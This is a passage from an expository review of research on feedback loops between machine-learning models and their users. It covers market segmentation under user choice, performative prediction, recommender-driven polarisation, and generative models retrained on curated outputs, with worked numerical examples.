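A corner is stable if each group strictly prefers the model it is using, meaning that the system returns to the corner after a small disturbance. If a group would be better off with another model, the corner is unstable, because the first few users who try that model do better and the rest follow. When loss depends only on the distance between a model and a user's ideal, for example, groups that want 0 and 5 cannot stably share one model while a group that wants 1 uses another.

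The exception occurs where F is flat. A group can keep dividing its use between models if they are equally good for it and each is already the best possible. When the loss has a single lowest point, such models must be identical, as happens, for instance, if all users want the same thing. Dean, Curmei and colleagues call this balanced state fragile because arbitrarily small changes in the groups' risks can destabilise it.

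Fragile states can still last a long time. If the two groups of programmers wanted +0.1 and −0.1 instead of +1 and −1, an imbalance would grow by only 2% per round with γ = 1 and take about 35 rounds to double. Over that many rounds, random variation between batches of data could easily matter more than the preference.

### Copying a model

If a company duplicates a model that is already in equilibrium and sends half of each group's users to each copy, nobody gains by switching, because the copies are identical. But Dean, Curmei and colleagues prove that this state is unstable if the original model was less than ideal for at least one of its groups. A small disturbance then leads to a state with strictly lower total risk. Finite samples of user data are enough to cause such a disturbance, so in practice the copies will not stay identical.

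The instability arises because the original model compromises between the two groups. A model that could infer from a programmer's existing code whether to write long or short comments might serve both groups equally well, and its copies would then be much less likely to separate. This is presumably an important difference between simple predictors and large language models, which can adapt to context without retraining.

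Dean, Curmei and colleagues simulated three equally large groups and two models. They started from an even allocation and disturbed it slightly in three ways, each of which led to a different segmented state. So chance can decide which groups share a model, even though the groups' preferences make some split inevitable. In another simulation, with 50 groups, they repeatedly divided a randomly chosen model into two copies until there were as many models as groups. Total risk fell, but some groups ended up worse off after a new model was added.

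They also tested the dynamics on 2018 census data from California. Three models predicted people's commuting times from information such as education, income and mode of transport. The users were six racial groups, each making up between 1.2% and 61% of the population. Each group began with about a third of its use on each model and ended up using only one. Total risk fell throughout, although the risk for individual groups sometimes rose.

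The researchers used real data but simulated the switching, because commuters do not choose between such models. They also defined the groups by race beforehand. The result shows that the differences between these groups were large enough for the mechanism to work, but not that individuals would sort themselves by race if they could choose.

### What happens with only one model

With a single model, badly served users can only stay or leave, like the non-native speakers who give up on speech recognition. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for high overall accuracy combined with low accuracy for a minority. This can happen because training minimises average loss, and a small group contributes little to that average. The group contributes even less once some of its members have left.

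Their simplest case has the same two groups as the worked example, wanting +1 and −1. Each round, a fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group's users stays, and the same number of newcomers joins each group. A model at 0 treats both groups alike, with a loss of 1 for each. But if one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the model moves towards it, more of its members stay, and the model moves further. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this fair state is unstable and that the only other resting points are the two groups' ideals. A single model therefore ends up losing most of one group, whereas two models would serve one group each.

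Such a system can stay fair for a long time before becoming unfair. In one simulation, a classifier was initially about equally accurate for two groups of equal size, but in most runs its accuracy for the group that had become the minority fell rapidly after 300 rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues prevented this by changing the training objective. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the worst average loss over all populations similar enough to the observed one. This effectively gives more weight to the users with the highest losses, without requiring data on who belongs to which group. In the same simulation, accuracy for the minority stayed at about 80%.

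They also tested the method on a text autocomplete task with 1,000 responses from online workers. The workers reproduced tweets in African-American or Standard-American English, rated the system and said whether they would use it again. They then simulated the feedback loop from these answers. For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slight decreases for Standard-American English. The workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing, so the study is better evidence of how well the system handled each dialect than of whether real speakers would leave.

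*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that some common fairness rules can make a shrinking group shrink faster. If people leave because of errors, a rule that equalises average loss across groups preserves the groups' shares, but a rule that equalises something unrelated to why they leave may not.

### Good splits and bad ones

In the worked example, separation helped everyone, and total risk fell from 1 to nearly 0. But falling total risk only guarantees that a system reaches a local minimum, which may be far from the best one.

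Suppose three groups, with 45%, 45% and 10% of users, want 0, 1 and 5. The best arrangement for two models has one at 0.5 serving the two large groups and the other at 5 serving the small group, for a total risk of 0.225. In another stable arrangement, one model sits at 0 and serves only the first group, while the other sits at 1.73 and serves the remaining two. The total risk is then 1.31, almost six times as high.

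No user has a reason to leave the bad arrangement alone. Members of the middle group are 0.73 away from their current model and 1 away from the other, so each would be worse off switching individually. If they all switched together, the other model would retrain to 0.5 and serve them better. The small group would then have a model to itself, but the first group would lose its perfect fit. Even this bad split is better on average than a single model for everyone, which would sit at 0.95 and have a total risk of 2.05.

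Finding the best split is the same problem as k-means clustering, in which an algorithm sorts points around a fixed number of centres. Dean, Curmei and colleagues point out that this problem is computationally hard in general, so there is little reason to expect users and models to solve it through small improvements. The split with the lowest total risk can also serve a group very badly if that group is small enough.

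Specialised models may also become worse at serving people other than their own users. In *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, Su and Dean (2024) simulated services that predicted whether people in Alabama had a job, and let each person choose the service that worked best for them. As the number of services rose, each became more accurate on its own users but less accurate on the whole population. That loss would matter to someone whose circumstances change, or to a newcomer who must pick a service without trying them all.

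### How people choose

The proof of segmentation assumes that users keep moving towards better models, however small the advantage. Dean, Curmei and colleagues give the example of users who switch only if the improvement exceeds some threshold. Switching this way still never raises total risk, but it no longer guarantees segmentation. If the programmers in the worked example needed an improvement of 0.5, nobody would switch at the initial difference of 0.4. The split would start only if copy A had more than about 56% of the long-comment group.

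Su and Dean instead let a fraction ζ of users choose at random. They also update a model after every user, which is closer to how online services work than retraining on exact averages. They prove that the models still settle where no small change to any of them lowers the average loss. In the two-group example, random choice narrows the split but doesn't remove it. The models settle at 1 − ζ and −(1 − ζ), which is ±0.8 if a fifth of users choose randomly.

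Users' memory also affects whether the models split. Under multiplicative weights, a group's past use carries over, so small advantages add up. Su and Dean discuss another common rule, in which each user chooses a model with probability proportional to $e^{-c \cdot \text{loss}}$ and past choices have no effect. With the two groups of programmers and full retraining, this rule splits the copies only if c is greater than 0.5. At c = 0.4, any difference between the copies shrinks by about a fifth per round, and they merge. At c = 1, each copy ends up with about 98% of one group. So the copies can remain alike if people neither form habits nor care much about the difference in quality.

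Loyalty has a different effect from reluctance to switch. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each user has a favourite platform for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as habit or brand. The user goes there with probability τ and otherwise picks the most accurate model. When τ is at least one half, some markets have only one possible end state, and in it one model does arbitrarily badly on the full population, even though a single model that is good for everybody exists. The paper calls this the overspecialisation trap, because a model cannot learn to serve people whose data it never gets.

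The bank and the studio are an extreme case: τ = 1 because employers decide which copy their programmers use. The two copies differ because their users differ, and the initial conditions have no lasting effect. When τ is below one half, there may be several end states, and a small early difference can again determine which one the system reaches.

In simulations with census, film-rating and product-review data, Narang and colleagues found large performance gaps between specialised models and one trained on everyone. On the census task, one specialised model was only about 60% accurate on the full population, roughly 18 percentage points below the model trained on everyone. Training it partly on other models' predictions closed nearly all of the gap. But the researchers assigned users' favourite platforms by clustering similar users or by product category, so the platforms' audiences differed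 from the start. If users' loyalties were unrelated to their needs, the models would receive more similar data, which would work against a split.

### More complex models and shared data

Most of these proofs assume convex losses, meaning that training has no misleading local minima, but neural networks do not satisfy this condition. F is concave even without convex losses, because the lowest of a set of straight lines is concave regardless of the models that produce them. Convexity guarantees that retraining finds the best model for the current users. A neural network might get stuck before it does so, which could leave additional resting points. When Narang and colleagues replaced their linear models with small two-layer networks, the models still overspecialised, so the effect is not limited to convex problems. It is unclear how far this applies to large networks that can serve many groups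 at once.

Sharing data stops the services from specialising. Su and Dean compared their separate services with a version in which every service trained on all users' data, and the services in that version all converged towards the best single model for the whole population. When users were mostly well informed, sharing gave a higher average loss than keeping the data separate, because it prevented specialisation. Sharing was better when choices were mostly random, since there was little useful specialisation to lose and each model learned from more data.

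Partial sharing can bring models closer together while their users stay apart. If each copy in the worked example took half its training weight from a common pool that represented all users equally, the copies would settle at +0.5 and −0.5 instead of +1 and −1. Under multiplicative weights, even that smaller difference would eventually sort the users completely. Someone who looked only at the models would therefore underestimate how segmented the market was.

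### When models change the data itself

So far, users' needs have stayed fixed and only their choice of model has changed. The broader theory of performative prediction covers any loop in which deploying a model changes the data. For instance, a forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers elsewhere. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the framework and the idea of a performatively stable model, one that is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model.

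Suppose a model predicts a number, and the average outcome is 1 + 0.5θ when the prediction is θ. If the model starts at 0, retraining moves its prediction to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2. A copy that starts at 4 moves to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25. The copies never exchange data, but the distance between them halves every round, so they converge on the same prediction.

The general condition, as Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, set it out, is

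$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

Here ε is how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, and β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change. In this formula, γ measures how steeply the loss curves around its minimum, not the users' responsiveness. If ρ is below 1, there is one stable model, and repeated retraining reaches it from any starting point. Isolated copies in identical environments will therefore converge to the same model if their predictions influence the data only weakly.

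Data from outside the loop makes it easier to guarantee that the loop will settle. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a fraction of the data never responds to the model, ρ shrinks by that fraction. A loop with ρ = 1.5 may not settle, but if 40% of its data is unaffected by the model, ρ falls to 0.9 and the loop is guaranteed to settle.

Above 1, there may be several stable models or none. If there are several, two copies can settle on different ones. Farina and Perdomo describe a case with none, in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 0.5 and 0 if it is higher. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Something similar can happen when a decision depends on a cutoff, as when schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is low. Two copies half a cycle apart would disagree in every round, but both would pass through the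 same two states, so this is not a split in the sense used here.

Farina and Perdomo prove that an operator can always obtain stability by choosing at random among several models that a suitable learning algorithm produced as it ran. These models need not differ much. In the alternating case, a coin toss between a prediction of 0.5 and one barely above it is almost perfectly stable.

Stability is also a poor guide to a model's quality. According to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), the only stable model can be the one with the highest possible loss, even when ρ is below 1. An operator who retrains until the model stops changing would then end up with the worst model available.

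### Several models, one population

When several organisations deploy models, the outcome depends heavily on whose data each one sees. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes a population they all share, separate populations that also react to the other organisations' models, and fully isolated populations. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) uses navigation apps as an example of a shared population. Each app's recommendations change the traffic, and all the apps then observe the same travel times. If the apps use the same kind of model and the same loss, and the best fit is unique, full retraining gives them all the same model after one round, so mutual influence alone does not cause a split.

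Ride-hailing platforms are different, because each has its own demand, which also depends on its competitors' prices. For such cases, Narang and colleagues calculate a combined ρ as the square root of the sum of the platforms' squared individual values. If it is below 1, there is exactly one stable combination of models, and repeated retraining leads to it. The models may still differ, but only because the platforms have different customers or objectives. The condition gets harder to meet as more platforms join. If each platform's value is 0.4, the combined ρ is 0.98 for six platforms but 1.06 for seven.

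Competition for users can also fit this framework. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) models two banks whose borrower data depend on both banks' terms, because borrowers choose between the banks. The memoryless programmers are a similar case. The system has one common resting point when they respond weakly to quality, but that point becomes unstable and the copies separate when they respond strongly.

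A strong influence on shared data can also make a system unpredictable without splitting it. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study forecasters, such as hedge funds, whose predictions push the outcome in the opposite direction. If the forecasters update slowly enough relative to their influence, they converge on a single stable point. But at any fixed learning speed, enough combined influence can make the system chaotic. Two runs with slightly different starting points may then move far apart, come close together and separate again, without ever settling into two distinct states.

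## Theory: recommendations that change tastes

The programmers in the earlier examples kept their taste in comments even when they switched copies. But someone who reads short comments every day may come to prefer them. A recommender system, which selects the posts, videos or products that each person sees, can therefore change the tastes that its operator wants to predict. Two people who start with nearly the same tastes may develop different ones on the same platform, under the same rules.

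### Interest that feeds on itself

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models one person and one recommender. The person's interest in item a at time t is a number $\mu_t(a)$, positive for items they like and negative for items they dislike. Interest in an item rises when the person clicks on it and falls when they see it and ignore it.

Interest "degenerates" if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. Jiang and colleagues define a weak and a strong version:

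$$\text{weak: } \limsup_{t\to\infty} \|\mu_t - \mu_0\| = \infty, \qquad \text{strong: } \lim_{t\to\infty} \|\mu_t - \mu_0\| = \infty,$$

each with probability 1. The double bars stand for the distance between the two sets of interests, taken over all items. In the weak version, interest passes every limit at some point but may come back. In the strong version, it leaves for good.

Their two theorems concern an item that the recommender keeps showing forever. Apart from a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy requires only that there is some level $\mu_\circ$ with

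$$P(\mu_{t+1} > \mu_t) > 0 \text{ if } \mu_t \ge \mu_\circ, \qquad P(\mu_{t+1} < \mu_t) > 0 \text{ if } \mu_t \le \mu_\circ.$$

This very mild condition requires only that a high interest always has some chance of rising further and a low one always has some chance of falling further. Even an interest that tends to return to its old level can satisfy it, because a long enough run of chance moves in one direction will eventually carry it past any limit. Weak degeneracy is therefore poor evidence of a lasting split.

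Strong degeneracy requires two more things. No single step may exceed some fixed size, and the average change must point outwards once interest is extreme:

$$E[\mu_{t+1} - \mu_t] > \epsilon \text{ for very high } \mu_t, \qquad E[\mu_{t+1} - \mu_t] < -\epsilon \text{ for very low } \mu_t,$$

for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1.

In the simulation, a person clicks on an item with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, where $\mu$ is their interest in it. This probability is 50% at an interest of 0 and 73% at an interest of 1. A click adds δ to the interest, and ignoring the item subtracts δ. If δ is 0.01 and the platform keeps showing the item, two people who both start at 0 have a 50% chance of ending up with opposite feelings about it. If they start at 0.1, where they click 52.5% of the time, each has an 84% chance of ending up liking it,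 and at 0.2 the chance is 98%. So luck matters mainly for items that leave a person almost indifferent, while for other items the loop exaggerates an existing preference.

The result depends on how people react to repetition. Jiang and colleagues also analyse a simpler rule, $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$. If k is positive, interest normally rises or falls without limit. If k lies between −2 and 0, as it might for someone who tires of a song after hearing it too often, interest settles at −b/k however often the platform plays the song. Two people with the same k and b would then become more alike, even if they started far apart. In this theory, a recommender can speed up or slow down limitless drift, but it can't cause it in a person whose interests naturally settle.

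### Why accurate prediction speeds up the process

The simulated recommender showed five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. Averaged over 30 runs, the five algorithms moved interests away from their starting point in this order, from fastest to slowest:

1. The "Optimal Oracle" always chose the items whose δ was highest.
2. The "Oracle" knew the person's current interests exactly and chose the five highest.
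3. Thompson sampling learned from clicks and chose items according to random draws from its current estimates.
4. The upper confidence bound method (UCB) also learned from clicks, but gave a bonus to items it had rarely shown.
5. The random recommender ignored interests altogether.

Under every algorithm except the random one, both the recommendations and the person's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

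An accurate recommender changes a person's tastes quickly because it selects the items they are most likely to click on. The clicks raise their interest in those items, which puts the items at the top of the list again. A less accurate recommender spreads its choices over more items, so each one gets less reinforcement.

Adding a little random noise to the Oracle's predictions sped up the process, but more noise slowed it down again. Without noise, the Oracle knew the person's current interests perfectly and tended to stick to their initial favourites, even if clicks changed those interests only slightly. The noise sometimes brought up items with a larger δ, which then took over.

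In this simulation, Jiang and colleagues drew δ from between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half of the items a click lowered interest. They state that interest in every item goes to infinity, but for that half the average change points back towards 0 and the strong theorem doesn't apply, so the runaway interests come from the other half.

A growing pool of items can stop the process because the platform can then limit how often it shows each one. If five new items arrive at every step, the platform never has to show an item twice. But no fixed cap can hold if the pool grows more slowly than the number of recommendations, because the average number of showings per item then rises without limit.

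In runs of 10,000 steps, Thompson sampling stopped degenerating when the pool grew in proportion to time. UCB and the random recommender stopped even when the pool grew only with the square root of time, but this growth may only have delayed their degeneration. By the end, the random recommender had shown each original item only about 130 times, too few to have changed interest in any of them by more than 1.3. Both oracles kept degenerating at every growth rate, because new items make no difference if the recommender keeps showing the old favourites.

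### When creators adapt too

On many platforms, content creators also respond to recommendations. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) represents each user's taste and each creator's style as an arrow of length 1. A user likes a creator if the angle between their arrows is less than 90° and dislikes the creator if it is more.

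At each step, the recommender shows each user one creator. A user u who sees creator v changes according to

$$u' = \mathcal{P}\big(u + \eta_u\, f(v,u)\, v\big),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ rescales the arrow to length 1, $\eta_u$ is the users' update rate, and f is the strength of the reaction. It is positive if the user likes the creator and negative if not. The creator responds to J, the set of users who saw their work:

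$$v' = \mathcal{P}\Big(v + \frac{\eta_c}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} g(u_j, v)\, u_j\Big).$$

Here g is +1 for a user who likes the creator and −1 for one who doesn't, so creators move towards their fans and away from their critics.

Suppose two users at 80° and 100° both see a creator at 0°, with an update rate of 0.2 and full-strength reactions. The first user starts at (0.17, 0.98) and mildly likes the creator, so the update adds 0.2 × (1, 0) and moves the user to (0.37, 0.98), an angle of about 69°. The second starts at (−0.17, 0.98) and mildly dislikes the creator, so the update subtracts the same amount and moves the user to about 111°. A single recommendation has widened the gap between them from 20° to 42°. The creator stays at 0° because the two users' effects cancel out. If only the first user had seen the creator, and creators had an update rate of 0.1, the creator would have moved about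 5.5° towards that user.

Lin and colleagues prove that, from almost any starting point, all users and creators in such a system end up in one cluster arbitrarily close to a direction c, or in two opposite clusters arbitrarily close to c and −c. The main condition is that every creator has at least a fixed chance $p_0 > 0$ of reaching every user at each step. The proof also requires that any like or dislike has at least a minimum effect $L_f$, that $\eta_u$ is below ½, and that $\eta_c$ is at most $\eta_u L_f/2$. The result holds in any number of dimensions, so a population with many independent tastes would end up on a single axis.

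There are at most two clusters because moving away from a creator is the same as moving towards the creator's opposite. If every arrow in one cluster were reversed, the two would become a single cluster. Contact between the clusters strengthens the split, because a user who sees a creator from the other cluster dislikes the work and moves away from it, back towards their own side.

The proof shows that from almost any state, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to one of these outcomes. Every such sequence has a positive probability, so one of them will eventually happen, and the system can't leave the final state. But the proof gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. With 100 users, 50 creators and a mildly personalised recommender, the chance of any particular set of recommendations in one step is only guaranteed to be at least about 1 in $10^{257}$. Lin and colleagues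 leave the speed as an open question. Their simulations, with the same numbers of users and creators, polarised much faster, within 1,000 steps in nearly all experiments, even though they broke some of the proof's conditions.

Platforms sometimes add random recommendations to increase variety. In this model, doing so guarantees that the system meets the condition for collapsing into at most two clusters. Less personalised recommendations also led to faster polarisation, both in artificial data and in a simulation that started from real film ratings. If everyone sees every creator, all the creators respond to much the same audience and move in similar directions. Rewarding the recommender for variety didn't prevent polarisation either.

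Some user traits, such as age, don't respond to recommendations. When Lin and colleagues kept part of each user's arrow fixed, polarisation decreased. They suggest this may help explain why real platforms are less polarised than the theorem predicts. Their model also assumes that nobody joins or leaves. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) raises a broader objection, that mathematical update rules can't capture how people influence one another through language.

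### Showing only the most relevant creators

Many large platforms discard most of the available content before they choose what to recommend. Lin and colleagues model this by letting each user see only the k creators closest to their taste. Some creators then have no chance of reaching some users, so the theorem no longer applies. With n creators, n/k clusters (rounded down) can persist.

For example, 50 creators with k = 10 can form five groups of ten. Each user sees only the ten creators in their own group, because those are the closest to them. Those creators get feedback only from users in their group, so each group stays together and doesn't affect the others.

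The proof shows that such states can last, but not that the system will reach them. The simulations suggest that a small k preserves more variety. Lin and colleagues measured polarisation with an index that equals 1 when all creators point in the same or exactly opposite directions. With mild personalisation, the index was 1.00 when users could see all 50 creators, 0.50 when they could see ten, and 0.27 when they could see only one. Creators placed at random in the simulation's ten dimensions would also score about 0.27, so with k = 1 the loop destroyed very little of the original variety.

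However, each user saw almost none of that variety. The measured diversity of a typical user's recommendations fell from 0.42 with all 50 creators to about 0 with ten. The restriction prevents a split into two opposed camps by allowing a split into more groups, which are isolated from one another. This may be less hostile than a division into two.

### How people react to what they dislike

The opposite camps result mostly from the assumption that people move away from content they dislike. The table shows what happens to the users at 80° and 100° if the creator stays at 0° and only the second user's reaction changes.

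| Second user's reaction | Users after 1 recommendation | Users after 10 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Moves away | 69° and 111° | 15° and 165° |
| Ignores the content | 69° and 100° | 15° and 100° |
| Moves closer | 69° and 88° | 15° and 20° |

One experiment by Lin and colleagues comes close to testing this. They had the recommender withhold every creator a user would dislike, so no user ever moved away from anyone. In the version with mild personalisation, the average distance between creators fell to 0.13, compared with about 1 for two equally large, opposite camps. Such a small distance means the creators had mostly merged. Lin and colleagues describe this as severe polarisation because their index is close to 1 for a single cluster as well as for two. When the recommender withheld everything more than 45° from the user's taste, the distance stayed at 1.38, close to its value for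 randomly scattered creators, because many small groups survived.

### Splits without repulsion

Users' opinions can still move apart when content only attracts them, if the recommender shows them content with different stances. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives a simple example. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, and the platform shows content with a stance of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Each item moves the user's opinion a fraction α of the way towards its stance. If α is 0.1, two users who start at 0.49 and 0.51 will be at about 0.17 and 0.83 after ten items. They split because the cutoff gives them opposite content, even though their opinions were nearly identical at the start.

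De Pasquale and colleagues then replace a fraction ε of the recommendations with random content. In their simulation with ε = 0.2, opinions stayed away from the extremes and the gap between the two groups was smaller. The gap doesn't close, because a user above 0.5 sees content with an average stance of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and stays around that value, while a user below 0.5 stays around 0.1. If each item has only a small effect, hardly anyone crosses the middle. Random content moderates opinions in this model because it attracts people, whereas in the model with repulsion, a random item from the other side pushes them further away.

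De Pasquale and colleagues assume that people engage more with content that matches their opinion, so more random content reduces polarisation but also engagement, which is a drawback for the platform. Instead of random content, they suggest looking for items that offer a different viewpoint but suit the user in other ways. They also acknowledge that people sometimes engage with content because it enrages them, which their formula leaves out. A platform can combine engagement and polarisation into a single objective to find the best compromise. According to *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), some ways of doing this no longer guarantee stable opinions, even if the platform optimises the objective perfectly.

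The range of available content matters as well. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions*, simulated 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1. Content moved users' opinions towards its stance, more strongly the longer they watched, but users kept some attachment to their initial opinions. The researchers ran each setting 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time.

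When content could take only the stances −1 and 1, the population became highly polarised, even if most users started near the middle. Under these rules, a user who starts at 0.1 and sees only content at 1 ends up at about 0.91. With three to nine stances, a mild or neutral item usually became popular with everyone and drew opinions together. A user who starts at 0.5 and sees only neutral content ends up at about 0.09. With 11 or more stances, most users could find content close to what they already thought, and opinions changed little.

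This convergence depends on how the recommender measures popularity. When popularity counted for more than half of an item's score, one item typically reached everyone and polarisation fell. But the model measures popularity by counting likes from all users together. Davidson and Ye note that if the recommender identified groups of similar users, different items could go viral in different groups, which could presumably keep the groups apart.

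In the same model, stronger personalisation can drive people apart, but only in some populations. With 21 stances, a recommender that relied heavily on each user's past behaviour increased the spread of opinions by about a third in an initially neutral population, but slightly reduced it in a population that was already divided.

People may also learn to resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who adjust how much recommended content they consume. Under the paper's assumptions, recommendations eventually stop affecting these users' opinions directly.

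### Social ties

The people in these models influence each other only through the platform, if at all. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) adds a social network. A user's new opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion, their current opinion, their friends' opinions and the recommended creator's opinion. Users never move away from an opinion, and an average can't fall outside the range of the opinions that went into it, so this model produces clusters around creators but no drift to new extremes.

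Suppose two users start with opinions of −0.1 and 0.1, and each sees the nearer of two fixed creators at −0.5 and 0.5. At every step, a user's new opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion (20%), their current opinion (40%) and the creator's (40%). The users settle at about −0.37 and 0.37. If they become friends, and half the weight on each user's current opinion moves to the friend's current opinion, they settle at −0.22 and 0.22. The friendship reduces the final gap from 0.73 to 0.44, which is still larger than the initial 0.2. A friend with the same opinions would make no difference.

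Schüepp and colleagues prove that if users always see the same creators, opinions settle, and that more influence from friends means less from recommendations. This trade-off is partly built in, because the weights must add up to 1. They also prove that if users have no social ties and creators never change, a recommender that always picks the closest creator shows each user the same creator forever. The user's opinion then moves steadily towards that creator's.

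Their alternative recommender selects content close to the average opinion of everyone within d steps of the user in the network. In simulations with 600 users and 50 creators, d = 0 gave the usual personalised recommendations and led to distinct clusters. With d = 6, the clusters were weaker, but the content suited users much less well. The best balance was at d = 3, where clustering had dropped sharply and satisfaction was still high. This approach relies on users having some connections outside their own group. Schüepp and colleagues made friendships more likely between users with similar opinions, but a completely divided network would give the recommender no opposing views to average.

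Social influence can also unite a community without determining what it will agree on. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) combines a standard model of consensus with confirmation bias, so that recommendations have less influence on people who already disagree with them. When the platform recommends a low value, only one consensus is possible. Above a critical value, two more appear. Two communities with the same recommender might therefore each reach a different consensus if they started from different opinions.

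### Which comes first, separate networks or separate opinions

When people can change whom they follow, their network may divide before their opinions do. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1, each following about 15 others. Users shift their opinions towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own and ignore the rest. Occasionally, they unfollow someone they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post they agree with.

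Whether opinions or networks split first depends on which changes faster. If opinions change quickly, opposing camps form while people still follow members of both, but if opinions change slowly, people sort themselves into like-minded networks first. In one pair of runs with the same rate of unfollowing, making opinions change ten times more slowly reversed the order.

The type of recommender also matters. Zhao and colleagues compare one that selects posts close to the user's opinion with one that suggests accounts with many shared connections. When opinions and connections change at similar rates, selecting by opinion makes the network more likely to divide first. Where the network did divide first, this recommender also led users to drop accounts with opposing opinions about a third earlier.

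Reposting had a larger effect on the outcome. Among runs in which the network divided first, those without reposting nearly always ended in consensus, while many with reposting ended with two or more separate opinion groups. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the more varied opinions that reposts circulate, which preserve small differences and prevent the population from settling on one view.

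A network can score as highly segregated and still reach consensus, because the measure of segregation rises with the share of connections between people whose opinions are within 0.45 of each other. If everyone agrees, that share is 100%. A high score could therefore mean either a divided network or a united one, so a platform would also need to measure how far apart the opinions of unconnected people are.

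Zhao and colleagues suggest that platforms vary their response over time. Early in a debate, platforms could make reposts less visible and recommend varied posts that users would still find acceptable. Once groups have formed, platforms could suggest accounts based on shared connections instead of shared opinions. The simulations offer less hope for groups already far apart, because people who ignore everything outside a fixed range have no reason to move back towards each other.

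## Theory: selected outputs and models that share data

In the recommender models, the items came from outside or from creators who adapted to their audience. A generative model makes its own items, so users who choose among its outputs also influence what its successor can offer. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and users pick the one they want in higher resolution. The public dataset JourneyDB contains many of these picks, so later models can train on them.

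### Selection inside one model

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse such a loop. In each round, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where the reward r(x) measures how much users like output x. The next model learns to reproduce the picks exactly. When K is very large, the rule becomes

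$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{E_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the share of output x in generation t, and the denominator is the average of $e^r$ over all current outputs. An output becomes more common if its $e^r$ is above this average.

For example, a model might write short (A), medium (B) and long (C) comments in shares of 20%, 60% and 20%. Users prefer short and long comments to medium ones, with $e^r$ equal to 2 for A and C and 1 for B. B's share then halves relative to A's and C's in every round.

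| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 28.6% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 42.1% | 15.8% | 42.1% |
| 5 | 47.8% | 4.5% | 47.8% |

The distribution of comment lengths started with one peak and now has two, even though all users have the same taste. If someone adds a few medium-length comments to the training data, the gap between the peaks returns, because the share of medium-length comments roughly halves in each later round.

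Selection is weaker when users have fewer options to choose from. B would still have about 10% after five rounds if users saw four comments at a time, and 21% if they saw two.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. Those outputs keep their relative proportions, and all others fall to zero. A and C therefore end at 50% each, but if they had started at 30% and 10%, they would end at 75% and 25%.

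Nothing restores those proportions after a disturbance, so drift can eventually remove A or C, and one copy of the model may keep A while another keeps C.

An exact tie is also unlikely in practice, so an apparent split between modes can be one mode slowly replacing the others. If $e^r$ were 1.9 for C instead of 2, the first five rounds would look much the same, with A at 54% and C at 41%. But the ratio of A's share to C's would grow by about 5% per round, and after 50 rounds A would have 93%.

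Ferbach and colleagues point out that repeated picking and retraining is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models to produce what people prefer. That method usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the limit of many candidates, t rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as applying the method once with a penalty weight of 1/t, so each extra round lets the model move further from the original.

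They also tested the loop on an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image showed an airplane, airplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top class. This reward favoured no class explicitly, but the class proportions still grew more uneven, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others. Two operators who filter with different classifiers might therefore unintentionally end up with different mixtures of outputs.

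### How real data changes the result

When Ferbach and colleagues made two thirds of the training data real, the class proportions in the confidence experiment stayed roughly even. The comment example shows why. If a fixed fraction of every training set is real comments in the original 20–60–20 mixture, B can't disappear. With 10% real data, B settles at about 11%, so there are still two humps. With one third, all three lengths become equally common, and with half, B remains the most common at 44%. Real data also restores the balance between A and C after a disturbance, so drift is much less likely to remove either.

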